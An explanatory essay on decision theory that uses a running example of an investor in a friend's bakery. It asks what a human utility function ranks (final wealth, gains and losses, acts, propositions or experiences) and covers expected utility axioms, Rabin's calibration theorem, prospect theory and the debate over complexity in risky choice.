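# What a Human Utility Function Is Defined Over: Outcomes, Paths Through Time and Weighted Plans

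## What a utility function requires of the things it ranks

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to things so that whatever a person prefers gets the higher number. Economists use such functions to model choices about money, insurance and work, and philosophers use them to work out when a set of preferences is consistent. The standard theory of choice under risk, expected utility theory, goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and took its modern form after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. According to this theory, a person ranks risky options by the average utility of their possible results, weighted by probability. Anyone who wants to write down a utility function for an actual person must first decide what the numbers are assigned to.

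Suppose Nadia put $50,000 into a friend's bakery, and the friend now offers to buy her out for $40,000. If she stays in for another year, her stake will be worth either $70,000 or $20,000, which she considers equally likely. Her choice can be described in several ways. In money received, it is between a certain $40,000 and an even chance of $70,000 or $20,000. In changes to her wealth from the original $50,000, it is between a sure loss of $10,000 and an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $30,000. In terms of how she spends the next year, it is between a year of free evenings and a year of bookkeeping and worry that ends well or badly. As a choice of plans, it is between "sell now" and something like "stay, look at the accounts every quarter, and ask for another offer if the takings fall".

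All four descriptions fit the facts, but they lead to different models. Suppose a second investor put in only $30,000 and is otherwise like Nadia. The sums on offer are the same, so a utility function over money received must assign the same utilities to both investors' options. A function over gains and losses can assign different ones, because selling gives the second investor a sure gain of $10,000. The domain of a utility function is the set of things it assigns numbers to, and each of the four descriptions gives Nadia's function a different domain. An outcome is whatever the model treats as a final result, described in as much detail as the modeller chooses.

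### Ranking without risk

A ≽ B means that Nadia likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B that she likes A strictly more, and A ~ B that she is indifferent. A function u represents her preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if her ranking is complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains.

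Whether a real person meets these two conditions depends largely on the options. Comparing two investment portfolios is easy. It is much less clear, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that everyone must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Economists who equate preference with choice can dismiss this doubt, because someone who has to choose will choose. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, which makes completeness a demanding condition. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, many of them allow gaps in a person's ranking, provided she could fill them without breaking the other rules.

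Transitivity can fail when the basis of comparison shifts. Someone might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks, and end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the buyer sees the car, then the description of the car left something out. This reply preserves transitivity by adding detail to the options, which is a common move in this subject.

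Transitivity also has a more practical defence. Suppose Nadia likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. She now has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), made a simpler appeal to his own experience. When he noticed that his preferences formed such a circle, he felt the same discomfort as when he found that two of his beliefs contradicted each other, and once he compared the three preferences, he no longer held at least one of them.

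A utility function of this kind is ordinal, meaning that its numbers represent only the order of the options. Suppose one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. With even chances within each pair, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second pair now has the higher average. Nadia therefore can't use averages of ordinal utilities to decide whether to keep her stake in the bakery.

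### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If L and M are lotteries, pL + (1 − p)M is the mixture that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is the average of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

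Why should anyone rank lotteries by this particular average? Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the rule from conditions on preference alone. In the modern statement there are four, which hold for all lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries. Either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: some mixture of the best and the worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
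- Independence: a preference between two lotteries survives mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For any p above 0 and below 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she always ranks lotteries by the expected value of u.

Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people think death is such an outcome when the gain is $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

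The argument for independence is that only one branch of a mixture happens. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Nadia gets to choose between selling and staying (heads) or gets a week in Lisbon instead (tails). Lisbon is the same whichever she would pick, so it seems that it shouldn't affect her choice. People break this rule fairly often, most famously in a pair of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Independence has caused more argument than any other condition, but it is not explicit in the 1944 book. Mongin (1997) recounts in *Expected Utility Theory* that Jacob Marschak, and then Israel Herstein and John Milnor, derived the formula from explicit axioms in the early 1950s.

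The notation also implicitly treats a lottery whose prize is another lottery as a one-stage lottery, with the probabilities multiplied together. For example, a half chance of a half chance of $70,000 is treated as a quarter chance of $70,000. This follows automatically when lotteries are defined only as lists of probabilities, but lotteries defined this way cannot represent a preference for the suspense of a two-stage draw.

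### Building utilities from a point of indifference

The method for putting numbers on outcomes goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. It assigns a utility of 1 to Nadia's best outcome, $70,000, and 0 to her worst, $20,000. To find the utility of the middle outcome, she chooses between $40,000 and a lottery that pays $70,000 with probability p and $20,000 otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is 0.95 and the $40,000 when p is 0.1. Continuity guarantees a value of p in between at which she doesn't mind which she gets. If that value is 0.6, the $40,000 is exactly as good to her as a lottery with an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so u($40,000) = 0.6. The bakery offers only a 0.5 chance of the good result, so she sells it.

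In dollars, staying is worth $45,000 on average, which is more than the friend's offer. The utility function accounts for her decision without a separate term for caution, because $40,000 is two fifths of the way from $20,000 to $70,000 in money but three fifths of the way in utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. A modeller who sets the bottom at 10 and the top at 60 has to put the middle sum at 40, which is three fifths of the way up. The new function is 50u + 10, and it ranks every lottery exactly as u does. So does any function au + b with a greater than zero. These functions share only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, so it is meaningless to call one outcome "twice as good" as another, or to say that an outcome has no utility. Nor can anyone compare Nadia's numbers with her friend's, because two people could rank every lottery identically while one finds that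 the options range from torment to bliss and the other finds them all fairly bad.

The procedure works just as well on things other than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to holidays. If someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 for them. One could also apply the procedure to years of life or complete plans, as long as the person can answer the questions, which is a demanding condition in practice.

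Her answers will depend on what she takes the prizes to be. Suppose Nadia hears "$70,000 or $20,000" and pictures the year at the bakery that comes with both. Because she dislikes bookkeeping, she may then refuse to give up the sale unless p is at least 0.8. A modeller who wrote down only the sums of money will record u($40,000) = 0.8 and wrongly conclude that she is very cautious about money. The mistake will show up as soon as someone offers her a gamble over the same sums without the bakery.

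### Two functions, u and U

It helps to keep two functions apart. Small u has outcomes as its domain. Capital U has lotteries as its domain, and the person chooses whichever available lottery has the highest U. The theorem connects them: U(L) is the expected value of u. It follows that U is linear in the probabilities:

U(pL + (1 − p)M) = pU(L) + (1 − p)U(M)

A calculation shows where the linearity comes from. Suppose a lottery gives Nadia a 0.2 chance of $70,000, a 0.5 chance of $40,000 and a 0.3 chance of $20,000. She is indifferent between $40,000 and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of $70,000 and a 0.4 chance of $20,000, so by independence, replacing the $40,000 with that gamble makes the lottery no better or worse to her. Her total chance of $70,000 is now 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and otherwise she gets $20,000. The original lottery is therefore as good to her as staying in the bakery. Averaging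 the utilities gives the same figure, 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. The same steps reduce any lottery over the three sums to one that pays either $70,000 or $20,000, and the chance of $70,000 is the original lottery's U.

Because U is linear in probability, moving one percentage point of probability from $20,000 to $40,000 always adds 0.006 to U, whether it raises the chance of $40,000 from 0% to 1% or from 99% to 100%. Someone who values the last step to certainty more than the first step cannot have such a U over those outcomes.

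A person who breaks independence can still have a utility function. As Mongin explains, the ordering and continuity conditions are enough for some numerical function U on lotteries to exist, and independence gives U the form of an average. Without independence, she has no function u on the outcomes, as the modeller described them, that yields U by averaging.

The four axioms don't specify what an outcome is. It could be a sum of money, a number of years of life or a state of the whole world. But once the modeller has listed the outcomes, the person has to rank every possible lottery over them, including lotteries nobody will ever offer her. This is fairly easy with three sums of money. Now suppose the modeller learns about the bookkeeping and splits each sum in two, according to whether Nadia gets it after a year of free evenings or after a year at the bakery. She then has to rank lotteries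 over six outcomes. The extra detail lets the ranking reflect what she cares about, but it also requires more comparisons, some of them between things that could hardly happen, such as selling out for $40,000 today and then spending the year on the bakery's books anyway.

### Lotteries, acts and propositions

In *Frameworks for preference*, Jeffrey (1974) asks "what sorts of entities are the prospects p and q" when a person prefers p to q. The classic theorems give different answers. Each shows that sufficiently rich and coherent preferences have a numerical representation, but, as *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* observes, the theorems differ in their ontologies as well as in their axioms.

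For von Neumann and Morgenstern, the prospects are lotteries whose probabilities are given as part of the option, as in roulette. Nadia's case is slightly different because she came up with the bakery's even chances herself.

Savage built a theory for people in her position. It starts from states of the world, which are whatever the person is uncertain about and cannot control, and from consequences, which are whatever may happen to her. An act is a function that attaches a consequence to each state. Savage's example is a cook with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet; if it is rotten, there is no omelet and five good eggs have gone to waste. The saucer protects the omelet and leaves a saucer to wash.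 With P(s) for the person's own probability of a state and f(s) for the consequence of act f in that state, the value of the act is

U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

Savage showed how to recover both P and u from preferences among acts. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads is more likely, and enough such comparisons determine a single probability for every event. The zero and unit of u can again be chosen freely.

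Savage allowed consequences to include money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others or the will of God. He suggested calling them "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". A plan could also count as a single act, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". At the extreme, a person would choose one policy today for her entire life, which Savage thought ridiculous. He instead applied the theory to small, artificially simple worlds, but admitted that he had no general rule for choosing them.

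Savage's framework leaves the choice of consequences open but constrains how detailed they can be. One of his axioms is that knowing which state obtains should not change how the person ranks consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "I drink lemonade this weekend" violates this axiom because lemonade is better in hot weather. The consequence has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the ranking also has to cover every act, meaning every function from states to consequences. Savage's omelet example has two states and six distinct consequences, so there are 36 acts to rank. The cook can perform only three of them, and some of the others make no sense, such as getting a six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten.

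Jeffrey, working with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, did away with the separate categories. In that theory the objects of preference are propositions, which one can think of as sets of possible worlds. "Nadia sells her share" is a proposition, and so is "it rains tomorrow". An act is simply a proposition that the person can make true. To evaluate a proposition A, divide it into mutually exclusive ways A₁, A₂ and so on in which it could be true, and average their desirabilities by how probable each is given A:

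Des(A) = P(A₁ | A)Des(A₁) + P(A₂ | A)Des(A₂) + …

This formula works without final outcomes. Suppose "Nadia stays and ends up with $70,000" has a desirability of 1. We can divide it into a version where the friendship survives (probability 0.75, desirability 1.2) and a version where it doesn't (probability 0.25, desirability 0.4). The average is still 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The outcome is therefore itself a gamble, and each version can be divided again, so the calculation no longer distinguishes u from U. However, Jeffrey, in the chapter *Decision*, also writes desirability as the conditional expectation of a function u on complete possible worlds, so if the theory has final outcomes, they are whole worlds.

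The same chapter gives an example of why the description matters. A person may prefer trying to get $1,000 by work rather than by theft, even when the odds of success are the same. A model whose outcomes are "$1,000" and "$0" cannot represent this preference. Jeffrey therefore splits each state in which the person gets the money into one where she gets it by work and one where she gets it by theft.

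| Theory | What the person ranks | Where the utilities attach | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries | Outcomes | They come with each lottery |
| Savage | Acts, as functions from states to consequences | Consequences | The person's preferences among acts |
| Jeffrey | Propositions, including acts | Propositions at any level of detail | The person's beliefs, conditional on each proposition |

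Jeffrey's objects look the most natural for modelling a human being. People do have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as tomorrow's weather, and Jeffrey's ranking leaves out anything the person considers impossible. Treating one's own acts as ordinary events is somewhat awkward. A more serious worry is that the theory makes it easy to put off the question of what a person ultimately cares about, whereas Savage's requires the modeller to say what counts as a consequence before starting. A modeller using Jeffrey's theory can always stop at "ends up with $70,000" and give it a number, but the number will be right only if the person has already averaged over all the more specific ways that could happen.

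### Utility and felt satisfaction

The figure of 0.6 is only the probability at which Nadia would switch from a sure sum to a gamble. The axioms do not justify reading u as a measure of how good she would feel. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose mathematical expectation it is legitimate to take.

Economists in the 1950s argued at length over whether utility numbers at least measure strength of preference. Most theorists came to reject the idea because, as Mongin explains, strength of preference needs its own axioms. Those axioms lead to a separate function, which need not be a rescaling of u. Nadia, for example, prefers $40,000 to an even chance of $70,000 or $20,000, so on every permissible scale the step in utility from $20,000 to $40,000 is larger than the step from $40,000 to $70,000. This doesn't show that the lower step matters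 more to her, since she might regard the two steps as equally important and sell because she dislikes risk. The most prominent holdout was the economist John Harsanyi, whose attempt to connect expected utility with utilitarian ethics depended on utility measuring strength of preference.

*Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) later gave the two ideas separate names. It calls the weight of an outcome in a decision its decision utility, and the outcome's pleasantness or unpleasantness its experienced utility, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility". People can report experienced utility from moment to moment or judge a whole episode afterwards, but the retrospective judgements contain systematic errors. Those errors can lead someone to prefer one option when another is outright better, so that her choices show what she prefers but are a poor guide to what she would enjoy.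 Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, would stop using "utility" for a person's good altogether, arguing that "good" and "wellbeing" already express that meaning and that the third word has caused mistakes.

Preference and satisfaction can also differ without any error. Nadia might expect a miserable year at the bakery and stay anyway out of loyalty to her friend. Her utility function then ranks staying above selling, and she breaks no axiom. Savage wanted to base preference on decisions between acts and distrusted answers to introspective questions, so on that approach her decision to stay establishes that she prefers it. Her utility function can still take account of feelings if they are part of how an outcome is described. A modeller may describe the outcome she ranks as "an anxious year, then $70,000" or only as "$70,000", and the four axioms are compatible with either.

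## Choosing what an outcome records: wealth, changes or experiences

Bernoulli took the outcome of a gamble to be the person's total wealth afterwards. He assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth someone already has, so an extra $100 adds as much utility for a person with $10,000 as an extra $1,000 does for a person with $100,000. This assumption gives the logarithmic utility function u(w) = ln w, where w is total wealth.

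On this view, Nadia's decision about the bakery depends on what else she owns. Suppose she has another $10,000. Selling leaves her with $50,000, and staying leaves her with either $80,000 or $30,000. The average of two logarithms is the logarithm of the square root of the two numbers' product, so staying is as good to her as having √(80,000 × 30,000), or about $49,000, for sure, and she sells. If she has another $100,000, selling leaves her with $140,000, but staying is as good as having √(170,000 × 120,000), or about $142,800, for sure, so she stays. The two options are equally good when she has another $20,000. Bernoulli made the same point with a ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought a very poor man who found it would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.

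Nadia's answers don't fit a logarithm very well. She gave the $40,000 a utility of 0.6, on a scale where $20,000 has 0 and $70,000 has 1. A logarithm of total wealth gives 0.6 only if she has no savings and owes about $8,400. If she has savings, a modeller who wants to keep wealth as the domain needs a function that bends more sharply than a logarithm.

Bernoulli thought the bend showed how much money is worth to its owner. But the bend can also reflect a dislike of risk itself. Alaoui and Penta (2025) show in *What's in a u?* that this dislike is independent of the declining value of extra money. Either way, there is a limit to how much the function can bend.

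### Rabin's calibration theorem

Many people would turn down a coin toss that costs $100 on tails and pays $110 on heads. A person with logarithmic utility turns it down only if she owns less than $1,100 in total, since (w + 110)(w − 100) is smaller than w² only below that level. Someone with $100,000 would turn it down only if her utility function were about ninety times as curved at that level of wealth as a logarithm.

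In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that if a person maximises expected utility over wealth and refuses this bet at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum. The proof assumes only that each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before. It is easiest to follow if we divide her wealth into slices of $110.

1. By refusing the bet at wealth w, she shows that the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did: u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).
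2. The last $100 is the upper part of the $110 slice just below w. Since the upper dollars of a slice are worth no more than the lower ones, the last $100 makes up at most 100/110 of that slice's utility. The slice above w is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the slice below it.
3. This holds at every wealth level, so the slices keep shrinking on the way up. If the first slice above her current wealth is worth 1, all the slices above her together are worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11.
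4. On the way down, the slices grow by at least a tenth each time: 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on. The first eight add up to about 12.6.

Eight slices total $880, so losing $880 lowers her utility by more than any gain could raise it, and losing $1,000 lowers it further. Cox and Sadiraj's *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* uses a similar proof, in steps of $210, to establish the result for losses of $1,680 or more.

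The absurdity comes from compounding. If a modest reluctance repeats every $110, a slice of money $11,000 further up is worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as the next slice, and hardly anyone values money that way.

### Which assumption to give up

The argument combines three assumptions: that she maximises expected utility, that she refuses the small bet at every wealth level, and that her outcomes are levels of total wealth. Rabin blamed expected utility, while his critics challenged the other two assumptions.

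The economists Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, Roberto Serrano and Oscar Volij found it implausible that a person would turn down such bets over a wide range of wealth, because she would have to be far more risk-averse than economists' estimates suggest. Nobody has observed one person refusing the bet at every wealth level, but the argument also works for a narrower range of wealth. Rubinstein's *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics* gives a version in which someone refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 whenever her wealth is between nothing and $4,000. At some wealth levels, she must then also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $64,000.

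Caution over small sums is also common. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a sure sum and a gamble that paid either $30 or nothing. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's average payout in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take it 50% of the time. Participants took it 74% of the time. Even if they always took the sure sum when it was above the average, they must have given up $1 for safety in nearly half of the tasks where it was below. With an even chance of $30, a person with logarithmic utility would settle for $14 only if she owned less than $98. The experiment didn't track changes in anyone's wealth, but it's unlikely that so many of the participants were that poor.

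The other reply, which is logically stronger, is about the domain. The axioms leave open what an outcome is, so the prizes could equally be amounts of income, meaning what the gamble itself pays or costs. Cox and Sadiraj offer a function over income y that equals y raised to the power 0.9 for gains of a dollar or more, and 0.1 + 0.9y below that. Someone with this function refuses to risk $100 to win $110, however rich she is, because she would need to win about $149. But she will risk $1,680 to win $3,412. Her caution about small bets doesn't grow into extreme caution about large ones, because she measures the income from each new bet from zero.

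If only income counts, however, the model can't explain how a person's wealth affects the risks she takes, which was the one thing Bernoulli's theory explained well. Cox and Sadiraj therefore also allow each outcome to be a pair of amounts, initial wealth and income, which the model never adds together. Wealth can then affect her caution without Rabin's conclusion following.

Rubinstein points to another difficulty. Suppose a woman with $1,000 refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Starting from nothing, she prefers an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a certain $1,000, because such small differences hardly seem to matter at that scale. Now someone offers her the second gamble in two stages, first giving her $1,000 and then letting her accept or decline the small bet. Before she receives the $1,000 she prefers to accept the bet, but afterwards she prefers to decline it. A model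 with a separate ranking for each starting point needs a further assumption about which ranking she acts on. If utility is defined over final wealth, the conflict can't arise, because both descriptions lead to the same outcomes.

Abandoning expected utility doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that drop expected utility. Cox and Sadiraj found a different pattern of refusing small gambles, involving only positive payments, that would be a problem for any theory with a concave function of money gains. They leave open the empirical question of whether people show that pattern.

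### Utility over gains and losses

In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz proposed measuring utility from a person's customary wealth. He noticed that people preferred one chance in ten of $1 to a certain 10 cents, but preferred a certain $1 million to one chance in ten of $10 million. Rich and poor people bought both insurance and lottery tickets. With a single utility curve over total wealth, people would want to gamble only at particular levels of wealth, so Markowitz made the curve shift with each person's customary wealth. He also assumed that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

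Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built these ideas into prospect theory in 1979. A value function v assigns numbers to changes from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. It has three properties:

- It is concave for gains, so the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200.
- It is usually convex for losses, so each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before.
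- It is steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion.

They based the shape partly on perception. They compared money to brightness, loudness and temperature, which people judge against the level they have adapted to (Wakker, 2025, *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*).

In a 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman estimated v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses. The $110 gain then has a value of about 63 and the $100 loss a value of about −129, so the person refuses the bet if both sides get equal weight. She would need a gain of about $251 to accept. The table compares the functions so far, with the same equal weights.

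| What the outcome records | Utility function | Lose $100 or gain $110? | Gain needed to risk $1,680 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wealth, starting at $100,000 | Logarithm | Accepts | About $1,709 |
| Total wealth | Any concave function that refuses the small bet at every level | Refuses | No gain is enough |
| Income | Cox and Sadiraj's power function | Refuses | About $3,411 |
| Gains and losses | Tversky and Kahneman's value function | Refuses | About $4,222 |

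Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than the true probabilities when those are small and lower when they are large. This departure from expected utility is separate from the choice to define outcomes as gains and losses. A modeller could define outcomes that way and still weight their utilities by the true probabilities, as Cox and Sadiraj do with income.

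The best evidence that people respond to changes comes from two problems that Kahneman and Tversky gave to separate groups in 1979, with sums in Israeli pounds. One group imagined receiving 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing. The other imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between ending up 1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer. In the first group 84% took the certain option, and in the second only 31% did.

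If the groups were alike, no utility function over final wealth can produce both majorities. A function over changes in wealth can, provided people treat the initial payment as already theirs and measure gains and losses from that point. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though some effects were smaller than in 1979.

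The finding leaves open whether anyone has made a mistake. If the outcomes are changes in wealth, the two problems offer different prizes, and a person may answer them differently without breaking an axiom. If the outcomes are levels of wealth, the problems offer the same pair of options, and she has ranked them in opposite ways. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that attaching value to changes leads to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they offered the theory as a description of choice. So a modeller who wants to predict Nadia's behaviour has good reason to record her gains and losses, but one who wants to advise her first has to find out whether she would endorse valuing outcomes that way.

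### Preferences or difficulty in calculating

People might also depart from expected utility because gambles are hard to evaluate. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by removing the risk and keeping the arithmetic. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 with $25 each and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, the payment was the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the payment was the total in all the boxes divided by 100, so this example would pay $22.50 for certain. Participants valued each set of boxes by comparing it with a list of increasing dollar amounts.

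Taste can't explain misvaluing a mirror, since anyone who values this one at $18 is turning down money. Yet people undervalued mirrors of likely gains and overvalued mirrors of unlikely ones, with the reverse pattern for losses, just as they did with lotteries. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong in mirrors, even though the choices that revealed it there could not lead to a loss. The people who erred most on mirrors also tended to depart most from average payouts when valuing lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. Among university students playing for five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 54% as strong. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk and loss was a response to complexity.

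Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, blamed the instructions. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The median valuations of the remaining quarter were correct for mirrors and followed prospect theory for lotteries. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants valued some prospect above a strictly better one, such as 10% of $25 above 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Such confusion can look like the fourfold pattern, because someone who answers at random will tend to land near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance.

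In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the comprehension questions were there to train participants, who improved as they went along. Among the quarter who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries were still correlated. Both sides can be right, because the typical participant in this group valued the mirrors correctly while a substantial minority got them wrong, mostly in the predicted direction. But if the typical careful participant can work out the value of a mirror and is still cautious about the matching lottery, difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain the caution.

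The larger experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, with more than 4,000 participants, support the same conclusion. Their riskless tasks resembled the $30 gambles described above, except that every possible draw paid the same amount. When participants had to fill in a table of the possible payments before each choice, they took the "safe" option in 55% of the riskless tasks where one option was a simple sure sum, close to the correct 50%. They took it in 74% of the corresponding gambles. The remaining bias came mostly from people who had mistaken a riskless task for a risky one. They chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, against 53% for everyone else. A later experiment displayed both kinds of task in the same way, as Oprea had, and reminded people when there was no risk. In the first block of tasks, participants chose the "safe" option 53% of the time without risk and 76% with it.

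These results make it likely that many people's caution over small gambles is a real attitude to risk. Some risky choices may still be errors, since the tables failed to detect many of the mistakes people made in the riskless tasks. The results also provide little evidence about loss aversion, because the gambles involved only gains. This matters for the choice of domain, since losses are the main reason to record changes.

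Wakker thinks that even if Oprea's results hold up, they support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never confined their principles to risk, and they regarded the resulting choices as irrational from the start. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, likewise denies having rejected prospect theory, which was always meant as a description of how people choose. The remaining dispute is over how much of that description to carry over into an account of what people want.

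A person's choices can also change when her utilities don't, which is another reason for care in choosing what an outcome records. Kaj Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes a psychological model called decision field theory, in which a person's attention shifts between possible payoffs until one option has gathered enough support. Suppose option A gains 200 in one state and loses 200 in another, while option B loses 500 in the first state and gains 500 in the second. A person who dwells on the first state picks A. The next day she may dwell on the second and pick B, though her utilities need not have changed. A modeller could fit both choices by adding the day to the outcome, but that would record a shift of attention as if it were something she cared about. Sotala grants that some enormously complicated utility function could represent a human being,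 but doubts that it would be a useful guide to one.

The Israeli problems suggest a more practical test. Random answers to a choice between two options pull the result towards 50%, so noise can't explain majorities of 84% and 69% on opposite sides. But some people may have overlooked the initial payment. If Nadia gave the majority answer to both problems, the modeller could show her that the two problems lead to the same sums. She might then change one of her answers, as Savage did when he noticed a circle in his preferences, and total wealth would be enough to describe the outcomes of these choices. If she instead insisted that handing back 500 is worse than never having had it, the outcome should also record the loss.

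### Experiences and facts in the world

If Nadia does insist, her reason may be that losing money hurts. A stronger claim is that wealth, gains and losses matter to her only through what she will feel. The most general version is that the outcomes in anyone's utility function can only be that person's own experiences.

Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) presents an argument for this view in order to reject it. According to the argument, the outside world can influence a decision only through the decider's mind, so a person who compares outcomes can compare only the states of mind she expects to have. If someone says he would die to save others, a defender of the argument would reply that he must expect a few moments of satisfaction great enough to outweigh the rest of his life.

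That reply is psychologically far-fetched, and de Blanc doubts that a brain can register so much joy so quickly. His main objection is that the argument confuses Nadia's present mind, which makes the decision, with her future mind. Her present mind contains her predictions of what will happen if she sells or stays, and each prediction includes a picture of her future mind. Everything she uses to decide is in her present mind, but it doesn't follow that she has to value each prediction only by the state of her future mind. She can also consider whether the bakery survives, whether her friend is well, or how many people in the neighbourhood have ice cream. As long as she assigns each predicted future a number and averages those numbers by probability, her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

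This shows that a utility function may range over facts in the world. A commenter on de Blanc's post offered an example to show that people's preferences actually do. Your best friend is dying, and you have to choose between two pills. With Pill A, your friend recovers, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet him again. With Pill B, he dies, but you will believe that he recovered and moved far away, and you will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Pill B is clearly better if you judge only by your future experiences. The commenter expects you to choose Pill A because you want your friend to be healthy, not just to believe that he is.

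Another commenter objected that a perfect hallucination of the friend might itself be a conscious person, but replacing the conversations with forged letters avoids this problem. A better objection is that choosing Pill A might feel noble and choosing Pill B shameful, and a defender of the experience view can say that these feelings at the moment of choice decide the matter. They would have to outweigh both the decades of grief that follow Pill A and the decades of contentment that follow Pill B, which is the same implausible trade-off as in the case of the man who dies for others. Caring about the friend also explains the feeling, rather than the reverse, since the choice would hardly feel noble to someone who didn't already care whether the friend lived.

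A more technical objection in the same discussion is that people know the world only through their senses, so any function of the state of the world that a person can calculate must start from her perceptions and is therefore a function of perceptions after all. This is partly right, because if the outcome is her entire history of perceptions, it includes the moment when she learned what the pills do, and a sufficiently intricate function of that history could favour Pill A. But the objection concerns her evidence rather than what she ranks, which is the question in dispute. She can rank two outcomes differently even when nothing she ever perceives will differ between them. Suppose Nadia's friend sells the bakery and emigrates, and Nadia knows she will never hear from her again. Nadia can still prefer that her friend thrives. Her experiences will be the same whether or not the friend does,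 so a function over her experiences must give both futures the same number and cannot represent her preference.

She can't act on that preference, so an economist who equates preference with choice may decline to count it, though in Jeffrey's theory it counts like any other. But Nadia could act on it if she were able to secretly arrange help for her friend at a small cost and then forget having done so. Her decision would show whether she valued her friend's welfare or only her own peace of mind.

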